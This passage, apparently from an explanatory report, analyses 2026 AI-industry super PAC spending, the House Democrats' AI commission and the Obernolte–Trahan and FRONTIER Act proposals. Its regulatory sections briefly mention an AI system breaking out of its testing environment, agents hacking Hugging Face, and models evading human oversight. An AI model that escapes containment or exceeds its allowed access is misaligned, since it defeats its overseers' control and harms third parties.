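NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The network had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner also supported AI regulation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that the attacks had backfired. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before they began, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

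Calvin may be right that the attacks made Bores famous. But groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, and that much advertising would have raised almost anyone's profile. The result isn't enough to separate the effect of the backlash from the effect of his supporters' spending.

Molly White, the researcher behind Citation Needed, thought the larger purpose was to influence other politicians. She told NPR before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side would use the result "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg something similar. He thought Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would target them if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them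 to know it would support them if they did.

Leading the Future left Lasher alone although he had co-sponsored the same law, which fits that explanation and suggests that Bores's prominence mattered more than his vote. It is harder to say whether the threat worked. Bores said in a statement, quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), that the industry had set out to make people afraid and had instead learned "how ready people are to push back". Still, a state legislator without a rich network could reasonably see his defeat as a warning.

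### Why the totals for the Bores race differ

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. The figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) add up to about $23 million for the contest. Gothamist counted outside money from every source.

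| Total | What it counts | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $15 million | Both networks, for and against Bores | 22 June, the day before the vote | Michigan Public |
| $27 million | $19 million from all "pro-safety" super PACs for Bores, $8 million from Leading the Future against him | 26 June | Rogelberg |
| Over $23 million | Both networks, for and against Bores | Updated in July | WYSU |
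| Over $29 million | All AI and technology groups | Updated in July | WYSU |
| $21.3 million | Both networks, for and against Bores | 29 October | Sledge |
| About $23 million | Public First's $15 million for Bores, Leading the Future's $8.1 million against him | 5 November | Stan |
| Over $39 million | All outside spending, including Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher | After the primary | Gothamist |

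The figure from 22 June is low mainly because much of the money was spent late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 HOUR REPORT OF INDEPENDENT EXPENDITURES* (2026) shows that the PAC had spent $3.9 million on the race by 9 June. Transformer puts the PAC's final spending for Bores at $15.03 million, so it spent about $11 million in the last two weeks. That was 60% of the PAC's independent expenditures across all races by December.

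Rogelberg's total is higher because it includes other groups that supported Bores. You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and a group called Dream NYC had spent $581,549 by early June. Together with Jobs and Democracy's spending, that comes to $18.9 million, close to Rogelberg's $19 million. Describing the whole $27 million as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore misleading, even without considering the restriction on Anthropic's gifts.

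Sledge's figure is almost $2 million lower than Stan's, and the difference is not due to timing, since both appeared months after the primary. Transformer's tracker supports Stan's higher figure. Bores said his opponents had spent over $10 million, more than the $8.1 million Stan reported for Leading the Future.

### The Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed

Leading the Future also sought Democratic allies. In May 2026 it endorsed Representatives Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios. Sludge (2026) reported that the network's earlier choices included Gottheimer, another of the commission's co-chairs, and Yvette Clarke of New York, who had proposed new rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit.

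Leading the Future's stated test for candidates was support for a national framework, and these endorsements show that it did not require Democrats to oppose regulation. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman, said the group chose candidates through a questionnaire and by reviewing their records and public statements.

The network also preferred likely winners. Of the 28 candidates it had backed by early July, 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. That record is weak evidence that its ads worked, because AI groups mostly supported incumbents, who usually win anyway. The spending may have been meant to earn goodwill with sitting members who were likely to win, which it could do even if it didn't change the results. By early June the network's side had spent $982,690 on Torres alone, according to Transformer.

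### Is pro-regulation AI money still industry money?

Some progressives think the difference between the two networks hardly matters. *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) compared both with the pro-Israel lobby and argued that they were electing "the weakest Democrats in the bluest seats" to protect their profits. Andrabi is the communications director of Justice Democrats, which supported Allam, and so is not a neutral observer of her defeat. But the argument has a serious basis, because two companies can disagree about safety rules and still want many of the same things.

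Data centers are the clearest example. Anthropic and OpenAI both need enormous computing power and are planning large construction programs. Allam, unlike Foushee, wanted to stop new construction. A network with close ties to Anthropic therefore helped Foushee, whose position was better for Anthropic's business, while its ads avoided the subject. Public First's network was running ads for two of the commission's three appointed co-chairs, Foushee and Gottheimer, which Dayen thought presented "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest".

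Public First replies that its money does not all come from one company and that Anthropic's gift cannot be used for elections. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also donated. The network's record on regulation supports his claim that it is different from Leading the Future. It spent most of its money for Democrats on a candidate who had fought for a tougher law than the one New York adopted, and whose opponent was at least as committed to regulating AI.

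The donor records only partly support the claim of independence from Anthropic. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by 30 September, according to Transformer. About three-quarters came from the nonprofit Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, so the public cannot check the claim for that share. Another $4.05 million came from the Public First super PAC, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic executives and employees had supplied much of that committee's money in the second quarter. The traceable money therefore comes largely from people in the industry, including many at Anthropic.

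Much of Public First's funding can fairly be called "industry money," but that term is a poor indication of what the network wants from Congress. If Foushee wanted to please Public First's network, which helped her, she would support stronger safeguards for powerful AI models and resist a weak federal law that overrides state rules. Leading the Future wanted Democrats to support federal preemption of state rules. Foushee could satisfy both networks on data centers by continuing to oppose a moratorium.

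## January to September 2026: the commission's work and the party's dispute over AI rules

By mid-September 2026 the commission had existed for nine months and had not published a policy framework, though it had not missed a deadline. In June, Lieu said it would have a framework to propose to Jeffries "by the end of the year", for use if Democrats won the House, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Meanwhile, other Democrats put forward their own AI proposals, and the commission's most important public act was to reject one of them.

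### Whom the commission met

The commission had promised regular briefings with industry, academia and civil society, but its members gave few public details of their meetings. The best-documented meetings took place on a two-day trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, described in an 8 May press release from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026). The three co-chairs met researchers, students, educators, labor experts, startup founders, companies and state officials. They visited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the College of San Mateo, and met the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford's AI institute.

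Gottheimer's office did not name the companies, founders or labor experts. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so it would be useful to know whether the co-chairs met with either company, and for how long.

Gottheimer said the trip had shown what "a strong, smart federal AI framework needs to look like". Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future had used nearly the same words to describe the law his network wanted. The similarity proves very little, since any politician would describe a framework they favored this way. Foushee instead called for policies that put "people, labor, and human rights ahead of corporate interests".

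### The Labor Caucus letter of 5 March

Two days after Foushee's primary, the commission's five leaders received a letter from fellow Democrats who worried that workers would have too little say. The Labor Caucus (2026) is a group of House members who support unions, and its four co-chairs signed: Debbie Dingell, Steven Horsford, Donald Norcross and Mark Pocan. They sent a copy to Jeffries. They asked the commission to:

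- take a clear position against federal preemption of state AI laws;
- strengthen labor rights and access to collective bargaining, so that employers cannot use AI to weaken workers' power;
- consider workers at every stage, from AI research to job training to the use of AI at work;
- include labor representatives in any panel or meeting where it sought advice;
- consult members of the Labor Caucus often;
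- support transparency and accountability in the use of AI;
- support strong copyright and intellectual property protections;
- protect workers from harmful uses of AI, and prohibit uses that infringe civil rights or undermine democracy;
- use the federal government's purchasing power to set an example of responsible AI use.

The signatories called preemption "a brazen attempt to silence local voices" and warned against giving in to the industry's efforts to pass "light-touch regulation". To argue that their requests were popular, they cited a Gallup poll in which 80% supported AI regulation even if it slowed deployment, and a Marist poll in which two-thirds expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. These figures are good evidence that voters wanted rules, but weaker support for the request the signatories pressed hardest, because none of them concerned whether Congress or the states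 should write those rules.

The commission seems to have at least partly fulfilled the request for consultation, since the co-chairs met with labor experts in California and later listed labor among the groups they had worked with. In June, it had an obvious chance to take the position on preemption that the Labor Caucus wanted.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text published for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier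 models, the most capable AI systems. The draft would have made several duties compulsory.

The draft would place its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Each would have to publish a plan for handling "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also cover the risk that a model used inside the company might evade human oversight. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours.

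An outside auditor would check twice a year whether each large developer was following the law and had a good enough plan. The developer would hire the auditor, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditor and receive its reports. An auditor that went easy on a client would therefore risk its license, although it would still depend on companies for its income.

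**Liability.** A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million a day. Over a full year, that would equal 73% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but less than 2% for one with $20 billion. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, the US attorney general would bring these cases, and state attorneys general could do so in some circumstances. Fines do not compensate people harmed by an AI system. The draft seems to leave most of their claims to existing law, because it would not override state laws of "general applicability", such as ordinary negligence rules.

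**Preemption.** For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer does before deploying the model, so states could still regulate how people and companies use AI, including companion chatbots. Obernolte had described this division as "a federal lane and a state lane" in a January interview that Lieu's office reposted.

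The draft's division between federal and state authority mattered because it put the strongest state safety laws in the federal area. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois, although Roll Call found no difference in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also override a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

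The federal duties and the ban on state laws would both expire after three years. States would regain their powers when the federal rules lapsed, unless a later Congress renewed the ban without renewing the duties.

**Workers and data centers.** The draft would create a research hub on AI and work in the Labor Department, require more disclosure when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs, and fund AI education. It would also protect employees who reported violations of AI law. Most of these measures would produce information about job losses, whereas the Labor Caucus had asked for workers to have more power to bargain over them. On data centers, the draft included an Obernolte bill on liquid cooling, which would do far less than a moratorium on construction.

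### Why Lieu and his co-chairs rejected the draft

The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the draft within hours. In its *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They added that many of the organizations they had consulted agreed it could not be "the basis for productive dialogue". Lofgren and Pallone did not join the statement.

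The three co-chairs did not name any provision they objected to. They did not mention preemption, the most disputed part of the draft, although the Labor Caucus had asked for a clear answer on it. Their statement left it unclear whether they thought the draft was too hard on the states, too easy on developers, or both.

Lieu, who Roll Call said had undercut the draft, explained his position more fully on 9 June. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but said a sponsor in Congress first had to win the support of other members and outside groups. The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, had opposed the preemption provision. Lieu also said the statement represented only the commission's views, not those of the party's leadership or the caucus.

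Lieu also had a competing project. On 27 April, he and Obernolte had introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals on standards, research, government use of AI and help for workers, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office. The June draft included two of Lieu's bills and one of Foushee's, so their complaint was probably about the rules for frontier models, the preemption of state laws or the way Trahan had proceeded, rather than the whole package. Lieu may also have wanted the commission to set the party's position before Trahan did, though he did not say so.

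The co-chairs' rejection of preemption suggests that the commission didn't simply do what Leading the Future wanted, because that network wanted Congress to preempt state laws. The decision fits better with the views of Public First, whose co-founder Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. But unions and civil liberties groups with no stake in either network also opposed preemption, so the decision is weak evidence of whose influence mattered.

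Carson argued that the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. He was right about rules for developing models, because a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train or test their systems would have to wait for Congress. His argument is less persuasive about AI harms in general, since states could still regulate the products people use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued more carefully that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", though some of the state child-safety laws he wanted to defend would probably have survived.

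*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), a statement from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and feared that companies would have to reveal trade secrets.

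Others besides the commission contributed to the draft's failure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but found opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader who controlled the floor schedule, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, for an AI bill.

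### The narrower FRONTIER Act

The six supporters of the draft tried again on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act. It kept the risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size. It also narrowed the preemption. The national standard would cover transparency, auditing and reporting for catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The June draft had identified developers by revenue, but Franklin said the new bill would use their spending on AI research and development.

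Peters said the criticism of the first draft had led to a better bill. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and described the bill as an imperfect first step that could pass. Houchin cited an incident that week in which an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists none of the commission's five leaders as sponsors. Two of them would still have a say over the bill, because the House referred it to Energy and Commerce, where Pallone was the senior Democrat, and to Science, Space and Technology, where Lofgren was.

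### Innovation, safety and the progressive alternatives

The dispute over the draft was mostly about safety rules and state laws. Democrats also disagreed about whether those were the right issues to focus on.

The New Democrats put innovation and job training first. Their Innovation Agenda of July 2025 proposed tax credits for employers that retrain workers, more apprenticeships, more money for scientific research and a "start-up visa" for skilled immigrants, according to Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025). It also called for a refundable child tax credit. Representative Sam Liccardo, who led the coalition's work on technology, said Trump led "the most anti-innovation administration in American history", citing its immigration, tariff and research policies. The agenda was partly an attempt to win back allies Democrats had lost in Silicon Valley.

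In the Senate, Mark Warner of Virginia, a former technology investor, offered another centrist plan in July 2026. One bill in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would give AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, secure access to large online platforms. It would also require the agents to be loyal to the user and restrict what they do with personal data. Warner was trying to regulate AI by increasing competition, which would help some technology companies at the expense of others.

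Progressives were more willing to confront the industry as a whole. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* described several proposals:

- Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a moratorium on data centers, cooperation with China on AI safety and protection for workers whom AI displaces. He also introduced a bill to abolish super PACs.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, and had launched investigations into their effect on electricity bills.
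- Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez supported the moratorium and asked Congress to investigate how data centers affect water quality.
- Representative Ro Khanna proposed hiring one million Americans for public works and technology training, but stopped short of a moratorium.
- Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had his own AI tax proposal.

Sanders went further in June, announcing a bill to give the federal government a 50% stake in major AI companies. The government would have votes and board seats, and the proceeds could pay for dividends or programs such as Medicare. Trump also said he would discuss federal stakes with AI companies, which shows that the issue does not fit the usual party lines well. The two ideas might differ greatly in practice, since Sanders wanted the power to block companies' decisions, while Trump spoke of the public as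 "a partner".

These proposals could mostly coexist in one law. Congress could require audits of frontier models, tax data centers and pay for apprenticeships. A moratorium is harder to combine with the New Democrats' agenda, because they hoped to encourage the growth of AI models and companies need data centers to train and run them. Congress would also have to choose between preempting a state's law and letting the state enforce it.

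In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* criticized the party for still not explaining what it would do about AI. When Axios asked Senator Ed Markey in May what Democrats would change if they won Congress, the article noted, he said they would hold hearings. The criticism was fair to the party as a whole but harsh on the Democrats who had written detailed bills. The party had not agreed on a choice among those bills, which was the job Jeffries had given the commission.

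### Where the commission's members stood

The commission's five leaders were closer to the Democrats who wanted a federal framework that the industry could accept, though they did not all act alike. None of the five was among the progressives whom Axios identified as leading the resistance on AI.

| Member | Stated position on federal and state law | June statement against the draft | Trahan–Beyer letter of 16 September |
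|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu | Wanted one federal standard instead of rules from many states | Joined | Signed |
| Foushee | Opposed Trump's order against state laws; open to a federal framework | Joined | Signed |
| Gottheimer | Said House Democrats could accept preemption with carve-outs | Joined | Did not sign |
| Lofgren | Wanted Congress to pass a federal standard; called Trump's order unlawful | Did not join | Did not sign |
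| Pallone | Opposed blanket moratoriums on state laws | Did not join | Did not sign |

Lieu fits best with the members seeking a bipartisan deal, although he rejected Trahan's first attempt. Gottheimer's bill for AI testing in finance and his remark about carve-outs put him closest to the industry's position. But he joined the statement against a draft that contained both preemption and carve-outs, so he was generally open to preemption but would not accept every version of it.

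Foushee's position is harder to classify. She had helped write the New Democrats' agenda, but by May she was talking about labor and human rights much as the Labor Caucus did. A close primary against a progressive could explain the change in emphasis, although she had also cited her civil rights record in January. She did not adopt the progressives' main demand on data centers.

Pallone had the most sympathy for state laws, and Lofgren had the most experience with technology companies' objections to regulation. Their absence from the June statement does not necessarily mean they liked the draft. They were senior members of the two committees that would handle such a bill, so they had reasons not to commit to a position.

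### 13 to 17 September: a sudden demand for action

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026). Amodei also cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

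Jeffries appeared on the same ABC program the next morning. He said Congress should act now to "slow down the pace of development in order to protect the American people", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). He said AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met that Tuesday. Goldstein reported that Jeffries also pointed to the commission, which he said was meant to work out what needed to be done and then present "an aggressive framework" so that Congress could act.

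This message was more urgent than the one Jeffries had given business leaders on 2 June, two days before the commission rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft. He had told them that AI regulation must be "bipartisan and thoughtful and as comprehensive as possible", and that Democrats would try to revive the bipartisan process in the next Congress (Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, *Leader Jeffries at CNBC CEO Summit*, 2026). In September he wanted action before the election, but the commission's framework was not due until the end of the year. He also presented the slowdown as accepted by the companies' own chief executives, so his support for it was not by itself a break with the industry.

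On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer of Virginia led a letter from seven Democrats and three Republicans calling for an "urgent Congressional response" to recent AI incidents. They said dozens of bipartisan bills had already come out of committee, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office. The letter went to Speaker Mike Johnson and to Jeffries. Lieu and Foushee, two of the commission's co-chairs, signed it, so they were urging their own leader to move bills while their framework was unfinished. At a press conference that day, Lieu, Trahan, Beyer and Sara Jacobs of California each said that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough.

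A second letter the same day went only to Johnson. Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, had asked him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Liccardo, George Whitesides, Lieu and Trahan led the letter. Lieu was now working with Trahan, whose draft he had dismissed three months earlier, and with Liccardo, the New Democrat who had promoted the Innovation Agenda. Democrats could agree that the House should vote more easily than they could agree on a bill, and they could also use the request in their campaigns because Republicans controlled the calendar.

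Johnson indicated that the recess would go ahead. On 17 September, Jeffries criticized Republicans for leaving Washington until the midterms without acting on AI safety, as PBS News' *Jeffries calls on Republicans to stay in Washington* (2026) reported. That afternoon, Truthout republished Goldstein's article about the commission's donors.

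## The September 2026 report and the money behind each commission member

Goldstein's article opens with the ABC interview in which Jeffries cited the commission as his main example of what Democrats were doing about AI. Goldstein described the commission as "stacked with lawmakers who've received a bonanza in campaign funding from Big Tech". He wrote that campaign finance records reviewed by The Lever showed the five-person commission was "filled with" Democrats who had received outsized support that election cycle from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. He added that the spending seemed intended to shape the party's response to AI, "particularly if Democrats win a majority in November".

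Campaign finance records can confirm or refute a claim about who received what, but they can't show a donor's intent, as Goldstein acknowledges by writing "seems". Truthout put the claim about motive in the subheading and labeled the piece "News Analysis", which suits an article that reports sums and then infers motives from them.

The headlines are blunter than the text. Truthout's calls the lawmakers "Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs". The Lever's original, to judge by its web address, called them "Big AI's favorite Democrats". A reader would take either description to fit all five, but the text says the commission is "filled with" such members, which could be true even if one or two didn't fit. The text's phrase "this election cycle" also excludes some of the older money that critics cited in December, including Bankman-Fried's for Foushee in 2022 and Fairshake's for Gottheimer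 in 2024.

### Super PACs, executives and investors

Truthout's headline mentions only super PACs, while Goldstein's text also counts executives and investors as AI donors. Under this broader definition, an article can truthfully say that AI donors support a member whom no AI super PAC has ever helped. The definition also combines contributions that a member chose to accept with super PAC spending, which a member cannot refuse.

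"AI-linked" is a loose description too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in both AI and cryptocurrency, and its founders fund super PACs for each, so someone could call a crypto super PAC "AI-linked" because of its donors. By October 2026, crypto and AI super PACs had spent money in 24 of the same races, according to White.

Individual gifts raise a similar problem. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker matches donors to AI companies by the employer they list. White's database, Tech Influence Watch, combines gifts from companies with gifts from people associated with them. A gift from an engineer who likes a candidate's position on immigration can therefore be counted in the same total as a company PAC's gift meant to secure a meeting about AI.

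"Big Tech" is a poor description of the super PAC money. The term usually means companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and little of the money is known to have come from them. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* reports that such companies' PACs gave about $2.3 million to campaigns in the cycle, while the two AI networks spent $62.8 million, about 27 times as much.

### What each member received

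The table gives totals for the 2026 cycle, mostly from Tech Influence Watch, which is run by White's newsletter, Citation Needed. The figures in the last column include both AI and crypto donors, except Foushee's, which covers AI donors only.

| Member | Super PAC support | Who spent it | Direct contributions from the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foushee | $1,621,658 | Jobs and Democracy PAC (AI) | About $9,000, as of August |
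| Gottheimer | $512,385 | Not named, but not Leading the Future | $105,100 |
| Lofgren | $109,274 | Protect Progress (crypto) | $84,000 |
| Lieu | $106,348 | Protect Progress (crypto) | $43,300 |
| Pallone | None found | None found | No figure found |

The super PAC support totals $2.35 million, 69% of it for Foushee. Hers is the only sum in the table that definitely came from an AI super PAC.

Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent the whole $1,621,658 on Foushee's March primary, according to Citation Needed. Transformer lists $1.27 million of this under her own district, North Carolina's 4th, and $337,778 under the 6th, where she wasn't running. A search of Transformer's list for only the 4th District would miss about a fifth of the money.

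In August, Citation Needed put direct contributions to her campaign from AI companies and their staff at about $9,000, less than 1% of what the super PAC spent to help it.

The records do not show whose money paid for those ads. Dario Amodei gave to the Public First super PAC two months after the primary. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave that super PAC more than $2 million, but Axios reported this in its account of the second quarter, so their money probably also came too late to pay for the ads.

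**Gottheimer.** On election night, White's *Election results* listed $512,385 in super PAC support for Gottheimer and $105,100 in direct contributions. The table covers both crypto and AI super PACs and does not name the one that supported Gottheimer.

Gottheimer can be ruled out as one of the Democrats whom Leading the Future supported. Transformer's *Think Big* lists 17 people whom the network's Democratic arm had spent money for or against by 1 December, and he is not among them. The sums add up to the committee's total, so no payment is missing. They also account for practically all of the $10.6 million that the whole network spent supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed, so no other part of it paid for him either.

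That leaves Jobs and Democracy PAC and the crypto super PACs as the most likely sources. Transformer puts Jobs and Democracy's independent expenditures at $18.49 million. Bores and Foushee account for $16.65 million of that, leaving about $1.84 million for everyone else, more than enough to cover the $512,385. But Fairshake and an affiliate had supported Gottheimer in 2024, and their network had much more to spend. Without the spender's name, there isn't enough evidence to count the $512,385 as AI money.

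Citation Needed showed no spending for Gottheimer by crypto or AI super PACs in his 2 June primary, and none yet for the general election. The $512,385 was therefore spent between June and election night. Because of the 48-hour reporting rule, The Lever could have seen any large sum spent by mid-September. It could not have counted money spent after 17 September, and White's total does not separate spending before that date from spending after it.

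If the money came later, Goldstein's description of Gottheimer must be based on direct contributions. As of June, he had received $70,300 from ten companies and people associated with them. Public First Action's issue ads about Gottheimer probably helped him too, but neither total includes them.

Protect Progress, the arm of the Fairshake crypto network that supports Democrats, spent $109,274 on Lofgren and $106,348 on Lieu before California's June primary. Citation Needed lists no AI super PAC for either. Truthout's headline is accurate for these two only if "industry" includes cryptocurrency.

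Both members received direct contributions from AI donors. Lofgren's included money from Google, Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway. The same page lists $84,000 for her in one line and $57,000 for the whole district in another, without explaining the difference. Lieu's donors included Google, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. His total was $21,800 in June, according to Citation Needed, so it roughly doubled by the end of the cycle. The Lever's review may have missed some of the increase.

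The headline is least accurate for **Pallone**. Shortly before New Jersey's primary, Transformer found that AI super PACs had spent $661,899 in the state, all of it for Rob Menendez in the 8th District. Think Big's later list does not include Pallone either. He may well have received direct contributions from technology companies, as senior members of the Energy and Commerce Committee usually do, but those are not super PAC support.

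### An endorsement without money

Leading the Future, the network most readers would think of when they see "industry super PACs", made no independent expenditures for any of the five.

It did endorse Gottheimer. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called on him to disavow the endorsement, and made the same demand of Yvette Clarke, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. Of these five Democrats, only Clarke appears on Think Big's list, with $289,695. Although the endorsement isn't financial support, it is evidence that the network liked Gottheimer's views, and probably better evidence than a sum of money from an unnamed super PAC.

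According to Common Dreams, the network's three biggest beneficiaries in June were the Democrats Jesse Jackson Jr., Melissa Bean and Ritchie Torres. None of them served on the commission. The network also supported members who hardly needed help. Think Big spent nearly $300,000 on Val Hoyle of Oregon, who won 78% of her primary vote, and hundreds of thousands on Jimmy Panetta of California, who did not seem to face serious competition, according to the New Jersey Globe. Leading the Future could likewise have supported Lieu, Lofgren or Pallone, even if they hardly needed help.

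### How many of the five should have had AI money?

"Outsized" implies a comparison, and one way to make it is to look at what share of members of Congress attract any AI super PAC money.

AI super PACs spent on 68 of the roughly 470 House and Senate seats on the ballot during the cycle, or 14.5%. If Jeffries had picked five members at random, he would on average have chosen 0.7 whose seats had attracted AI super PAC money. The commission had one such member for certain, Foushee, and a second, Gottheimer, if an AI super PAC paid for the support he received.

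One out of five is unremarkable. The chance that a randomly chosen member's seat had no AI super PAC money is 85.5%, so the chance that all five seats had none is 0.855 to the fifth power, or 46%. More than half of randomly chosen commissions would therefore include at least one seat with such money. About 16% would include two or more, which is less common but hardly suspicious.

The baseline was lower when the article appeared. By the end of June, the two biggest AI PACs had spent money on 40 House and Senate candidates, according to CNBC. At that rate, a random group of five would include 0.4 such candidates on average. Foushee alone still puts the commission above that average, but so would any one member the PACs had spent money on.

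The commission looks more unusual when crypto super PACs are also counted. White found that crypto or AI super PACs had spent money in the primaries for 88 seats, three of them held by Foushee, Lofgren and Lieu. A random group of five would include an average of 0.9 holders of those seats and have about a 5% chance of including three or more.

However, the crypto money seems to have had little to do with the commission. Protect Progress spent $107,387 on Lou Correa and $107,940 on Dave Min, two other California Democrats, neither of whom was among the commission's five leaders. It spent almost the same amounts on Lofgren and Lieu. Protect Progress was apparently buying a similar package of advertising for several California Democrats at once.

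Five people are too few for this kind of test to show much. Reclassifying Gottheimer alone changes the result from ordinary to fairly uncommon. The five also weren't a random sample. Jeffries chose members with experience in technology policy, and two of them represent California, where many of the donors live. Technology donors might favor such people even if there were no commission, so neither a high count nor an average one would prove whether donors were targeting it.

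### How large were the sums?

Comparing dollars gives a clearer answer, at least for Foushee. By the end of June, the two PACs CNBC covered had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates, an average of $1.1 million. About $23 million of that was spent on Bores. The average for the other 39 was roughly $530,000, and Foushee received three times that amount.

Foushee also had more super PAC money behind her than any sitting House Democrat on Think Big's list. Torres came closest with $1.12 million, followed by Joe Morelle of New York with $985,529. The median for the 11 sitting House Democrats whom Think Big supported was $388,674. AI super PACs spent nothing on most members of Congress, so "outsized" if anything understates Foushee's $1.62 million.

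Her colleagues' situations are different from hers. The next table compares four of the commission's leaders with other House Democrats whom crypto or AI super PACs supported.

| House Democrat | Led the commission | AI and crypto super PAC support | Direct contributions from the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie Torres | No | $2,835,723 | $326,784 |
| Valerie Foushee | Yes | $1,621,658 | About $9,000 |
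| Derek Tran | No | $1,015,758 | $36,800 |
| Jimmy Panetta | No | $748,664 | $30,500 |
| Josh Gottheimer | Yes | $512,385 | $105,100 |
| George Whitesides | No | $476,254 | $48,250 |
| Zoe Lofgren | Yes | $109,274 | $84,000 |
| Dave Min | No | $107,940 | About $13,000 |
| Lou Correa | No | $107,387 | About $18,000 |
| Ted Lieu | Yes | $106,348 | $43,300 |

Among the Democrats these super PACs supported, Gottheimer is in the middle for the amount received, and Lofgren and Lieu are near the bottom. This comparison leaves out the many Democrats who got nothing, and even $106,348 is more than most House members received from these super PACs. But it is hard to call that sum outsized when Protect Progress spent about the same on Correa and Min.

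White's election-night totals come to about $246 million in crypto and AI super PAC money, with $112 million for general elections and the rest for primaries. The commission's five leaders held 1.1% of the seats on the ballot and received just under 1% of the money. The four other than Foushee received about $728,000 in total, roughly a third of what an even split across seats would have given them. The comparison is crude because the $246 million includes attack ads and expensive Senate races, but it gives no sign that super PACs spent unusually heavily on the commission as a group.

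### Direct contributions

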